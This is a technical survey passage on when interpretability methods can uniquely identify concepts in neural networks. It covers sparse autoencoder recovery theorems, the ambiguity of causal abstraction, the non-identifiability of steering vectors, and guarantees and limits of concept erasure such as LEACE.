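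The main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, allows approximate reconstruction and an SAE with fewer features than there are atoms. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(n)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the $n$ most common. An SAE with $n$ features whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom with

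$$p_i \ge C\,T(n)$$

where $C$ depends on neither $n$ nor $m$. As the SAE grows, the tail shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer. The theorem assumes that every text has exactly $k$ active atoms, that the SAE uses the same $k$, and that each atom is sometimes active without any given other atom.

Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need that word and another for "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the vocabulary has room for them.

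The number of atoms the theorem guarantees grows slowly with the number of SAE features, $n$. If the probability of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the tail is of order $n^{1-\alpha}$, and the number of guaranteed atoms is of order $n^{1-1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 2$, this is $\sqrt{n}$, so an SAE must be four times as large to double the number. With the constant set to one, the theorem guarantees only about 360 atoms for an SAE with 131,072 features. Simulations recovered a much larger fraction, which suggests that the bound is loose.

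#### Hierarchies

A narrow concept such as "jazz" is never active without "music", which violates the last assumption. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE has features that are active in the same texts as the parent and each child, but their directions may differ from the atomic ones. If $w_1$ is the parent's direction and $w_2$ a child's, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

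$$z_1w_1 + z_2w_2 = (z_1+\lambda z_2)\,w_1 + z_2\,(w_2-\lambda w_1)$$

Both sides have the same active entries, because the child is active only when the parent is. The activations therefore can't determine the child's direction.

The apparent contradiction between this result and Dorrell's comes from their different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes the total strength of the code, so combining parent and child always lowers the loss unless they share a direction. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features but don't penalize their strength, so representing a text with both parent and child adds no penalty if the limit is high enough.

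Tests of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26–59% of the directions matched. For principal components, the highest share that matched was 15% and the median was 1%.

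Principal components are a weak baseline, because closely spaced eigenvalues make individual components unstable even when the subspaces agree. The persistence across sizes is more informative, since broad features would disappear if features only split, but it is evidence of stability rather than recovery. Because the constant is unknown, the theorem doesn't predict how many features should persist, so 70% neither confirms nor refutes it.

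Peng and colleagues found more direct evidence in labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features recovered every level best. Recovery of the feature for words beginning with "a" fell and then rose as the SAEs grew, as they had predicted for parent features. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features. This supports their view that splitting results largely from too tight a limit on active features, and it fits the difference between the two losses.

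### From trained labels to sparse concepts

All these results assume $y = Wz$. The log-ratio argument in the section on next-token prediction gives one reason why training might produce this relation, and Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, combine this argument with sparse recovery. They consider a classifier whose inputs are generated from hidden variables $z$ by an unknown, invertible and possibly nonlinear process. The true probability of each label is proportional to $\exp(v\cdot z)$, with a different vector $v$ for each label. The rows of the matrix $V$ are these vectors, centred so that they average to zero, and $r$ is the rank of $V$.

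If the network's representation has at least $r$ entries and training reaches the global minimum of the loss, the network's probabilities match the true ones. Comparing log-ratios, as Roeder and colleagues did for two models, shows that the representation must be

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = V$$

where $U$ contains the weights that turn the representation into predictions. The remainder $\nu(z)$ may be nonlinear, but $U$ sends it to zero, so it has no effect on the output. The part that affects the predictions is linear in the true variables, even though the input was not.

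To separate the variables, Zhou and Klindt assume that at most $k$ of them are active and that the labels depend on them only through $A^*z$, where $A^*$ is an $r$-row matrix with a spark above $2k$. Since $UA = V$, the matrix $V$ sends to zero every code that $A$ does. Both matrices have rank $r$, so they have the same null space, which is also the null space of $A^*$. The spark depends only on the null space, so $A$ has the same spark as $A^*$, and $Az$ determines $z$ uniquely. The network's dictionary $A$ is therefore suitable for sparse recovery, even though training included no sparsity term.

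The theorem makes recovery possible in principle, but a researcher who wants to use it still has to find $A$, and learning a dictionary is difficult. In simulations, sparse decoding trained with the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without those labels reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did worse as more became active.

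Zhou and Klindt also identify conditions under which single neurons match single variables, so no dictionary is needed. The network must have exactly as many neurons as variables, which rules out superposition. Its activations must be non-negative, and training must favour the solution with the smallest activations among those that are equally accurate. Their proof also assumes that the variables are non-negative and follow a particular exponential distribution.

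For a language model, the labels would be next tokens, and $r$ would be the effective complexity of the true next-token distribution. In this theorem, superposition occurs because the output depends on only $r$ combinations of a larger number of concepts. Researchers usually attribute superposition instead to the representation having too few entries for all the concepts that matter. If each of the $m$ concepts had an independent effect on the output, $r$ would equal $m$ and exceed the number of entries. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best representation is then generally nonlinear. In simulations with $r = 8$, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones whenever the representation had fewer than eight entries. But the proof assumes that the variables fill a full-dimensional region, which sparse codes do not, so neither theorem covers sparse concepts that outnumber the entries and affect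 the output independently.

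## Rival explanations that fit equally well, and the data that can separate them

The theorems on sparse codes are about what an activation contains. Many interpretability claims also describe the steps a network takes from input to output. Researchers usually test such a claim by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts, but incompatible claims can pass the same test.

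### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a network. An alignment map reversibly transforms the network's activation into new coordinates and divides them into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's intermediate variables and possibly some left over. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces one block of the base activation with the same block from the source. The researcher reverses the transformation, lets the network finish, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

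Suppose a network copies three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ into a hidden layer and then adds all three in one step. A candidate algorithm first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. To test it, we use the coordinates $(a+b,\ a-b,\ c)$ and assign the first one to the intermediate sum. The base input (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, −1, 3), and the source input (5, 4, 6) becomes (9, 1, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, −1, 3), which corresponds to the activation (4, 5, 3), so the network outputs 12. The algorithm also outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%.

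A rival algorithm first computes $b+c$ and then adds $a$. With the coordinates $(b+c,\ b-c,\ a)$, the swap gives 10 + 1 = 11 in both the algorithm and the network, and accuracy is again 100%. The test therefore can't determine which sum the network computes first, and the network computes neither sum separately.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

In practice, researchers train the alignment map by gradient descent and usually restrict it to rotations and reflections, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

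- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running real inputs. The map can be thought of as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the map can identify the input from its activation and write each variable's value into that variable's block. After a swap, the inverse map can pick an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes its answer.

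The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, because a model with small embeddings may be unable to rank some tokens as most likely, but this seems to be rare in practice.

A perfect map might exist and still be impossible to find, so they also trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike in being equal or unequal, $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. In the early layers of a small trained network, linear maps closely matched an algorithm that computes both equalities, but the match was much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Linear maps alone might therefore have suggested that the two equalities are available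 only in the early layers. In a randomly initialised network, which could not do the task, the most complex map still reached over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. For an algorithm that merely copies the first vector before computing the answer, though, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

The second task used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", the model should continue with "Ana". The candidate algorithm's only variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover this result.

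One way to avoid the trivial result is to restrict the map in advance, for example to linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps fitted well only as the model learned the task. But the restriction needs a justification, because a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and the low score will look like evidence against a correct algorithm. The next-token theorems give some support for linearity in the final embeddings, but the Pythia experiments intervene at the middle layer. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have supplied part of the computation. Nor does using only linear maps guarantee a unique answer, since both maps for the adding network were linear.

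Testing the map on different material is a useful check that doesn't assume linearity. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the nonlinear maps did poorly on the test sentences, apparently because they had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read the order. A map that passes this test is more credible, but both of the adding network's maps would pass it.

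### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways.

They first searched for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They called a circuit perfect if it computed XOR without error after they removed everything else. Then they interpreted each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if we count only those above 1.5, it computes AND. The interpretations of later neurons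 must be consistent with this choice, but often more than one choice works.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

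The totals are large partly because the numbers of readings for each neuron multiply. Six neurons with three acceptable readings each have up to 729 combined readings. But an explanation with AND in a certain place contradicts one with OR in the same place, so the ambiguity is real even if the count exaggerates it.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These figures leave out networks for which the search found no explanation, and the circuit search missed some explanations because it covered only sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped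 being significant beyond four gates.

This trend might not continue in language models, which learn a vast number of tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with hidden layers of up to 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which had only three neurons each. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This network is still far from a language model, and its narrow final layers made the enumeration possible.

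Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. It's also unclear why one extra neuron should count against an otherwise good explanation. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, for example by showing that they have no effect. This test might eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but Méloux and colleagues did not test how many.

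Another reply is to treat all the explanations that pass as one equivalence class. This works when they all lead to the same answer to the researcher's question. All 85 circuits give the same outputs on the XOR data, so a researcher who only wants to predict those outputs can use any of them. But a researcher who wants to stop the network from computing XOR might disable one circuit and find that another still works.

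### Steering vectors

Researchers add a steering vector $v$ to a model's activations at one layer to change its behaviour. The vector is often the average difference between activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. If adding $v$ makes the model more polite, that does not prove that $v$ is the direction the model itself uses to represent politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot support this conclusion. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's logits on a prompt $x$ is approximately

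$$\alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the sensitivity of each logit to each entry of the activation. If $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. For example, if there is only one logit and $J = (1, 1)$, the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all raise it by $2\alpha$, because they differ by multiples of (1, −1), which has no effect.

This argument requires a non-zero $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. A language model has more tokens than activation entries, so its Jacobian can have full rank, in which case no such vector exists. The Jacobian also varies between prompts, but the proof assumes the same vectors have no effect on all of them. If the Jacobian is (1, 1) for one prompt and (1, 2) for another, every non-zero vector changes the logit on at least one of them, and the two prompts together determine $v$.

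Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions have no effect by measuring how the activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose activations have 4,096 entries, only about 60 directions had appreciable variance, so they classed about 94% of the space as having no effect. But adding a vector along a low-variance direction may still change the output a great deal, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether such directions have no effect.

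Their main experiment tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama and in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector perpendicular to $v$ and used classifiers to score the resulting text. On average, the scores with and without the extra vector differed by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. In a test with several kinds of prompts, however, the differences reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

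We would also expect small differences if each trait had a unique direction. A random vector would be almost perpendicular to that direction, so adding one should barely change the trait. It does seem to change other things, since the perpendicular vector moved the logits by 54–105% as much as the steering vector had.

The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which the perpendicular vector moved the logits 27–53% less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But that replacement removes $v$ and adds something nearly perpendicular to it, so it moves the activation further, by about $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of $v$. The larger change alone would account for a reduction of about 29%. The reductions for Qwen were 27–33%. Those for Llama were larger, but $v$ also moved Llama's logits more than the perpendicular vector did, so removing $v$ is a bigger change.

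Another test compared two ways of extracting the vector, the average difference and the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. Both vectors may increase the trait equally, or neither may change it much. Only a comparison with unsteered text can distinguish these possibilities.

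The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A trait score can't distinguish between steering vectors that differ only in ways the score doesn't measure. The full set of next-token probabilities contains much more information, and the experiments don't show that it also fails to distinguish these vectors.

### Saying what the evidence determines

These cases illustrate the argument in Joshi and colleagues' paper on causality that an interpretability claim should name three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the claim covers. The equivalence class contains the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

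For a steering experiment, the estimand could be the change in average politeness score when a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at the middle layer. The intervention class would be the tested values of $\alpha$, and the equivalence class would include every vector that produces the same scores. An increase or decrease in the score would support the claim that $v$ can control politeness on the tested prompts. To claim that the model itself uses $v$ to represent politeness, the researcher would need further evidence, for example that $v$ works on other kinds of text, doesn't change other traits and combines predictably with other interventions.

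Neel Nanda and other researchers take a more pragmatic view and judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about another task only if it rules out explanations that would pass the first and fail the second. They point to SAE-based probes that fail when the data change. Their argument is a good reason to state the equivalence class, but it doesn't show that uniqueness is always necessary. A researcher can sometimes test directly on the new kind of data, and an explanation that is unique on one dataset may still fail on another. Naming the three things makes a claim easier to check, but shrinking the equivalence class takes additional assumptions or data.

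### Filtered datasets

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a differently titled abstract of the steering study, states that independence, sparsity or several environments can make the vectors identifiable. But the full paper lists structural constraints such as independence and sparsity as untested. Theorems about other settings give precise conditions for identifiability.

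In Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, an environment is a dataset that someone has filtered for certain concepts. The observed data are $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function that is one-to-one and differentiable. A concept's strength is $u = a\cdot z$ for some fixed vector $a$. Filtering for a strength near $b$ multiplies the density of the original data by a Gaussian factor centred on $b$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The unknown function distorts both densities equally, so it cancels in their ratio:

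$$\log\frac{p_b(x)}{p_0(x)} = -\frac{(u-b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

If $\sigma = 1$ and two datasets are filtered for strengths near 1 and 3, subtracting the first log-ratio from the second cancels the squared terms and leaves $2u$ plus a constant. The original dataset and the two filtered ones therefore determine $u$ up to scale and shift, however complicated $f$ is.

Each of the $n$ concepts contributes one squared term, and cancelling all of them takes $n+1$ filtered datasets plus the original, or $n+2$ in total. The theorem also requires linearly independent concept vectors and sufficiently varied target strengths. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The researcher does not need to know which concepts each dataset filters on. Earlier methods usually needed about as many datasets as $z$ has dimensions,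 because they aimed to recover all of $z$. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the requirement falls from about 1,000 datasets to seven.

In simulations with two to four concepts, the learned values had average correlations of 0.86–0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also tested a steering method on LLaMA, an early open model. It raised the model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%, while an existing method reached 28.8%. This experiment doesn't test the theorem, because they assumed that the model represents truth linearly.

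The theorem requires each dataset to be a reweighted version of the original in which only the chosen concepts affect the weights, which is hard to achieve with real text. If a researcher collects formal text from court records, the topic changes too, and the method may recover a mixture of formality and law. More datasets don't help if they all have this problem.

### Order in time

Token order can also help separate explanations that fit equally well. Suppose two uncorrelated concepts have variance 1 at every token, and that one has a correlation of 0.9 with its value at the previous token and the other 0.5. The covariance at a single token is the same for every rotation of the concepts, as in the section on spectral decompositions. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a correlation of 0.7 with its own previous value and 0.2, ignoring the sign, with the other's previous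 value. We can rule out this rotation by requiring each coordinate to be uncorrelated with the other's previous value. But if both concepts had a correlation of 0.7 with their own previous values, every rotation would fit equally well.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, allow concepts to influence one another both across tokens and within a token. They assume that activations are linear in the concepts $z_t$ and that

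$$z_t = \sum_{\tau>0} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ represent the influence of earlier tokens, $M$ represents the influence of concepts on one another within a token, and $\epsilon_t$ is independent noise. The influences within a token must not form loops. Under further conditions, a solution with as few links between concepts as possible recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

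The theorem requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere. It also requires earlier concepts to change the distribution of later ones in many different ways. The second condition involves third derivatives of the log-density, which are zero for a Gaussian, so the theorem does not cover the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 if the concepts are Gaussian. The links must also be sparse enough that no concept has a neighbour linked to all its other neighbours. Recovering the direction of the influences also requires linked concepts within a token to depend on different sets of earlier concepts.

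Earlier methods of this kind could handle at most a few hundred concepts because they had to compute many derivatives. Song and colleagues avoid this by making every relation linear, and then train an autoencoder with penalties on the noise and the number of links. But their method needs an invertible map between concepts and activations, which rules out superposition. Fixed matrices also describe attention poorly, because attention changes the influence of an earlier token depending on the content. Song and colleagues defend linearity as an approximation and a starting point, so for a real model the theorem is a reason to use temporal information but not a guarantee.

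### Sparse differences between texts

A third approach is the sparse shift autoencoder from the first section, which learns from pairs of texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, assume that the embedding is $Ac$, where $c$ lists the strengths of the concepts. For a pair of texts, the difference between the embeddings is then

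$$A\tilde c - Ac = A(\tilde c - c)$$

Concepts that stay the same within each pair cancel, so only the directions of the concepts that change need to be linearly independent. The model may therefore store more concepts in total than the embedding has entries (superposition), but the number that change within pairs can't exceed the number of entries.

The autoencoder's encoder and decoder are linear apart from constant shifts, and it must reconstruct these differences from codes that are as sparse as the true changes. Suppose there are three concepts, and each pair of texts changes either 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3, with equal frequency. The true code has two non-zero entries per pair. If we replace concepts 1 and 2 by their sum and difference, pairs that change only one of those two need three non-zero entries, so the average rises to 2.67. The sparsity limit excludes this solution, even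 though no pair changes just one concept.

The theorem requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one of the pairs where that concept stays the same. The three kinds of pairs above satisfy this condition, but the first section's pairs, in which sentiment and topic always change together, do not. When the condition holds, the method recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale, and the decoder's columns give a steering vector for each. Ordinary text may supply suitable pairs, because the condition can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair.

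The size of each change must also vary continuously, which is a problem for concepts such as tense. If two binary concepts each change by 1, their difference changes by 0, so the wrong coordinates can be sparser than the right ones. Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker, more technical condition is enough. The theorem also sets the sparsity limit to the true average number of changed concepts, which researchers don't know for real text. In practice, they choose a limit and train with the sum of absolute values instead of the number of non-zero entries, and the theorem doesn't cover that version of the method.

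## Guarantees for removing a concept

Concept erasure, the removal described in the first section, starts from labelled activations, whereas most of the methods so far look for concepts that nobody has labelled. Erasing a concept can serve fairness, for example by keeping a hiring classifier from using gender, and interpretability researchers also do it to see how the model's behaviour changes. In this section, $x$ is an activation and $z$ is its label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent.

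### Linear guardedness and equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider linear predictors, which compute $b + w\cdot x$, and losses that are convex in this output, such as squared error and cross-entropy. The activations linearly guard the label if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant. This holds exactly when both classes have the same mean activation. If $p$ is the share of examples with the concept, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means, then

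$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between activation and label.

Equal class means are enough to ensure that no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average convex loss over a class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. The average outputs for the two classes are $b + w\cdot\mu_1$ and $b + w\cdot\mu_0$, which are equal when the means are equal. A constant predictor with that output therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

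For the converse, suppose that a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. It must give the concept probability $p$. Since no small change to the weights can lower the loss, the gradient at $w = 0$ must be zero. That gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$$

so the covariance is zero. Belrose and colleagues prove the same equivalence for any number of classes.

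### The smallest edit

An affine edit $r(x) = Px + b$ changes the covariance with $z$ from $\sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$ to $P\sigma$, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\sigma = 0$. Replacing every activation with zero meets this condition, but it also removes all other information in the activations. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that achieves guardedness with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(x) - x\rVert^2$.

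We can derive it one entry at a time. After subtracting the mean $\mu$, treat the covariance of two quantities as their dot product. The linear combinations of entries that are uncorrelated with the label then form a subspace, and the closest point in it to the entry $x_i$ is the perpendicular projection of $x_i$. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the direction perpendicular to the subspace is

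$$\hat z = \sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

because any combination $a\cdot x$ has covariance $a^\top\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\sigma = a\cdot\sigma$ with $\hat z$, which is zero exactly when $a\cdot x$ is uncorrelated with the label. Apart from a constant, $\hat z$ is also the best least-squares prediction of the label. The entry $x_i$ has covariance $\sigma_i$ with $\hat z$, and $\hat z$ has variance $\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma$. Subtracting the component along $\hat z$ from every entry gives

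$$r(x) = x - \frac{\sigma\,\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}$$

This is the LEACE formula for a binary label and an invertible $\Sigma$. With more classes, the edit removes several directions in the same way. The edit changes each entry separately as little as possible in any coordinate system, so it is the smallest edit under every norm that comes from an inner product.

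For example, let past-tense and other texts be equally common, with labels 1 and −1, which only rescales the covariance. Suppose that

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma = (1, 0)$$

Then $\Sigma^{-1}\sigma = (2/3, -1/3)$ and $\sigma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\sigma = 2/3$. If we measure $x_1$ and $x_2$ from their means, the edit subtracts $x_1 - x_2/2$ from the first entry and nothing from the second, so

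$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; (x_2/2,\; x_2)$$

Since $x_2$ has zero covariance with the label, both new entries do too. Setting the first entry to zero would also remove the covariance, but the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE's change is smaller, at $2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, because it rebuilds part of the first entry from the second.

Older methods damage the representation more than LEACE does. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains linear classifiers for the concept and deletes their directions one after another. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the same covariance condition as LEACE to design minimal affine edits for steering.

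### What survives

Suppose an activation has one entry, which is −1 or 1 for formal text and −3 or 3 for informal text, with all four values equally likely. Both classes have mean zero, so the activation already guards the label, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. But a quadratic classifier that checks whether $x^2$ is above 4 makes no errors. If the next layer of the network has two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a linear probe on that layer can also recover the concept perfectly, because their sum is $|x|$, which is 1 for formal text and 3 for informal text.

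Even a linear score can be informative with a threshold. The rule "informal if $x > 2$" is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

### Leaks through a second classifier

Researchers often erase a concept such as gender from a model's activations, then train a classifier on the edited activations to predict something else, such as sentiment. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask whether this classifier's predictions can still reveal gender. They study log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities as logistic regression does. A representation is log-linearly guarded up to $\epsilon$ if no log-linear model can use it to predict the concept with a cross-entropy lower than that of the best constant prediction by $\epsilon$ or more. With no tolerance, this is equivalent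 to linear guardedness, because the converse proof above used only cross-entropy.

For a binary second classifier, they prove that its predictions leak less than $\epsilon$ if the representation is guarded against discretised models. A discretised model replaces each probability with one of two fixed values, such as 0.9 and 0.1, depending on whether it is above or below one half. The result holds because anyone who guesses gender from the classifier's yes-or-no prediction is using its straight boundary. A discretised model could apply the same boundary directly to the activations, so guarding against all such models also limits the leak.

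Ordinary linear guardedness isn't enough for this theorem. In the formality example, a "yes" from a binary classifier that tests whether $x > 2$ reveals the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version for accuracy. Suppose the two genders are equally common and no linear classifier can predict gender with accuracy above $1/2 + \epsilon$. If a binary classifier outputs "yes" for a share $s$ of women and $t$ of men, then guessing "woman" for each "yes" and "man" for each "no" has accuracy $1/2 + (s-t)/2$. The shares therefore differ by at most $2\epsilon$.

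With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose four equally common clusters lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is present in the first and third. The points with the concept and the points without it both have mean (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. A four-way softmax classifier can use these four vectors, multiplied by 3, as its weights. At (1, 1), its scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and it assigns the correct cluster a probability of 99.5%. The predicted cluster determines whether the concept is present, so a second log-linear model can recover the concept from the prediction. The general theorem covers any data that linear boundaries divide into regions where the concept has a single value.

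This matters for language models because their output layer is also a softmax over many labels. Each score is linear, but choosing the largest one is a nonlinear step. This undermines an argument in earlier work that such a layer couldn't recover an erased concept because it is linear.

Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear method to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Binary classifiers for pairs of professions then leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier's labels to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. This proves that classifiers can reveal gender after linear erasure from real representations, although one trained on an ordinary task may leak much less.

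### New data and related labels

LEACE uses means and covariances estimated from a sample, and its guarantee is exact only on that sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error on new data, where some difference between the class means remains after erasure. If the concept's original signal is strong relative to the estimation error, the square of this difference, after rescaling to unit variance, is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation and $n$ is the number of examples. Reaching a similar difference with 4,096 entries therefore takes over five times as many examples as with 768.

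The test used embeddings of face photographs from four image models. The measure was the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. After removal, this probability was exactly 0.5 for a linear probe on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires, and 0.54–0.55 on new data. For a small nonlinear network, it was 0.86–0.90.

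He and colleagues also prove that erasure over a whole population can conflict with erasure within groups. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and of men and women, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A linear score for profession is higher for nurses by $d$ within each gender. If $m_w$ and $m_m$ are the average scores of female and male surgeons, linear guardedness requires

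$$m_w + 0.8d = m_m + 0.2d$$

so male surgeons must score $0.6d$ higher than female surgeons on average. The same holds for nurses. Anyone who already knows the profession can therefore use the score to guess gender. With associated labels, no edit can remove gender both overall and within each profession unless it also removes all linear information about profession.

The biography experiments by Belrose and colleagues fit this result. For each profession, they compared how often a classifier recognised it correctly for men and for women. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings.

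He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes the covariance within each task group instead. They tested it on chest X-rays, aiming to preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung while removing the concept of a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. LEACE reduced a linear diagnosis probe's score from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant reduced it to 0.865. But the best linear or nonlinear attack within diagnosis groups still scored about 0.77 after either method. On the face photographs, where most label pairs were only weakly associated, the variant's advantage wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

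### Erasure against every predictor

An edited representation must be statistically independent of the concept to prevent every predictor from recovering it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that the most information that can remain is the entropy of the original representation given the concept. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many representations and that groups with different values of the concept share none of them. Reaching the limit also requires that the distributions are known and that every group has the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order.

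For example, suppose there are four equally likely representations, for female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. Merging the two kinds of nurse and the two kinds of surgeon hides gender and keeps one bit of information, the most that any edit hiding gender can keep. Merging female nurses with male surgeons, and male nurses with female surgeons, also hides gender and keeps one bit, but the result predicts profession no better than chance. An edit can therefore keep as much information as possible and still be useless for a particular task. The guarantee is also weaker for real embeddings, because their distributions have to be estimated.

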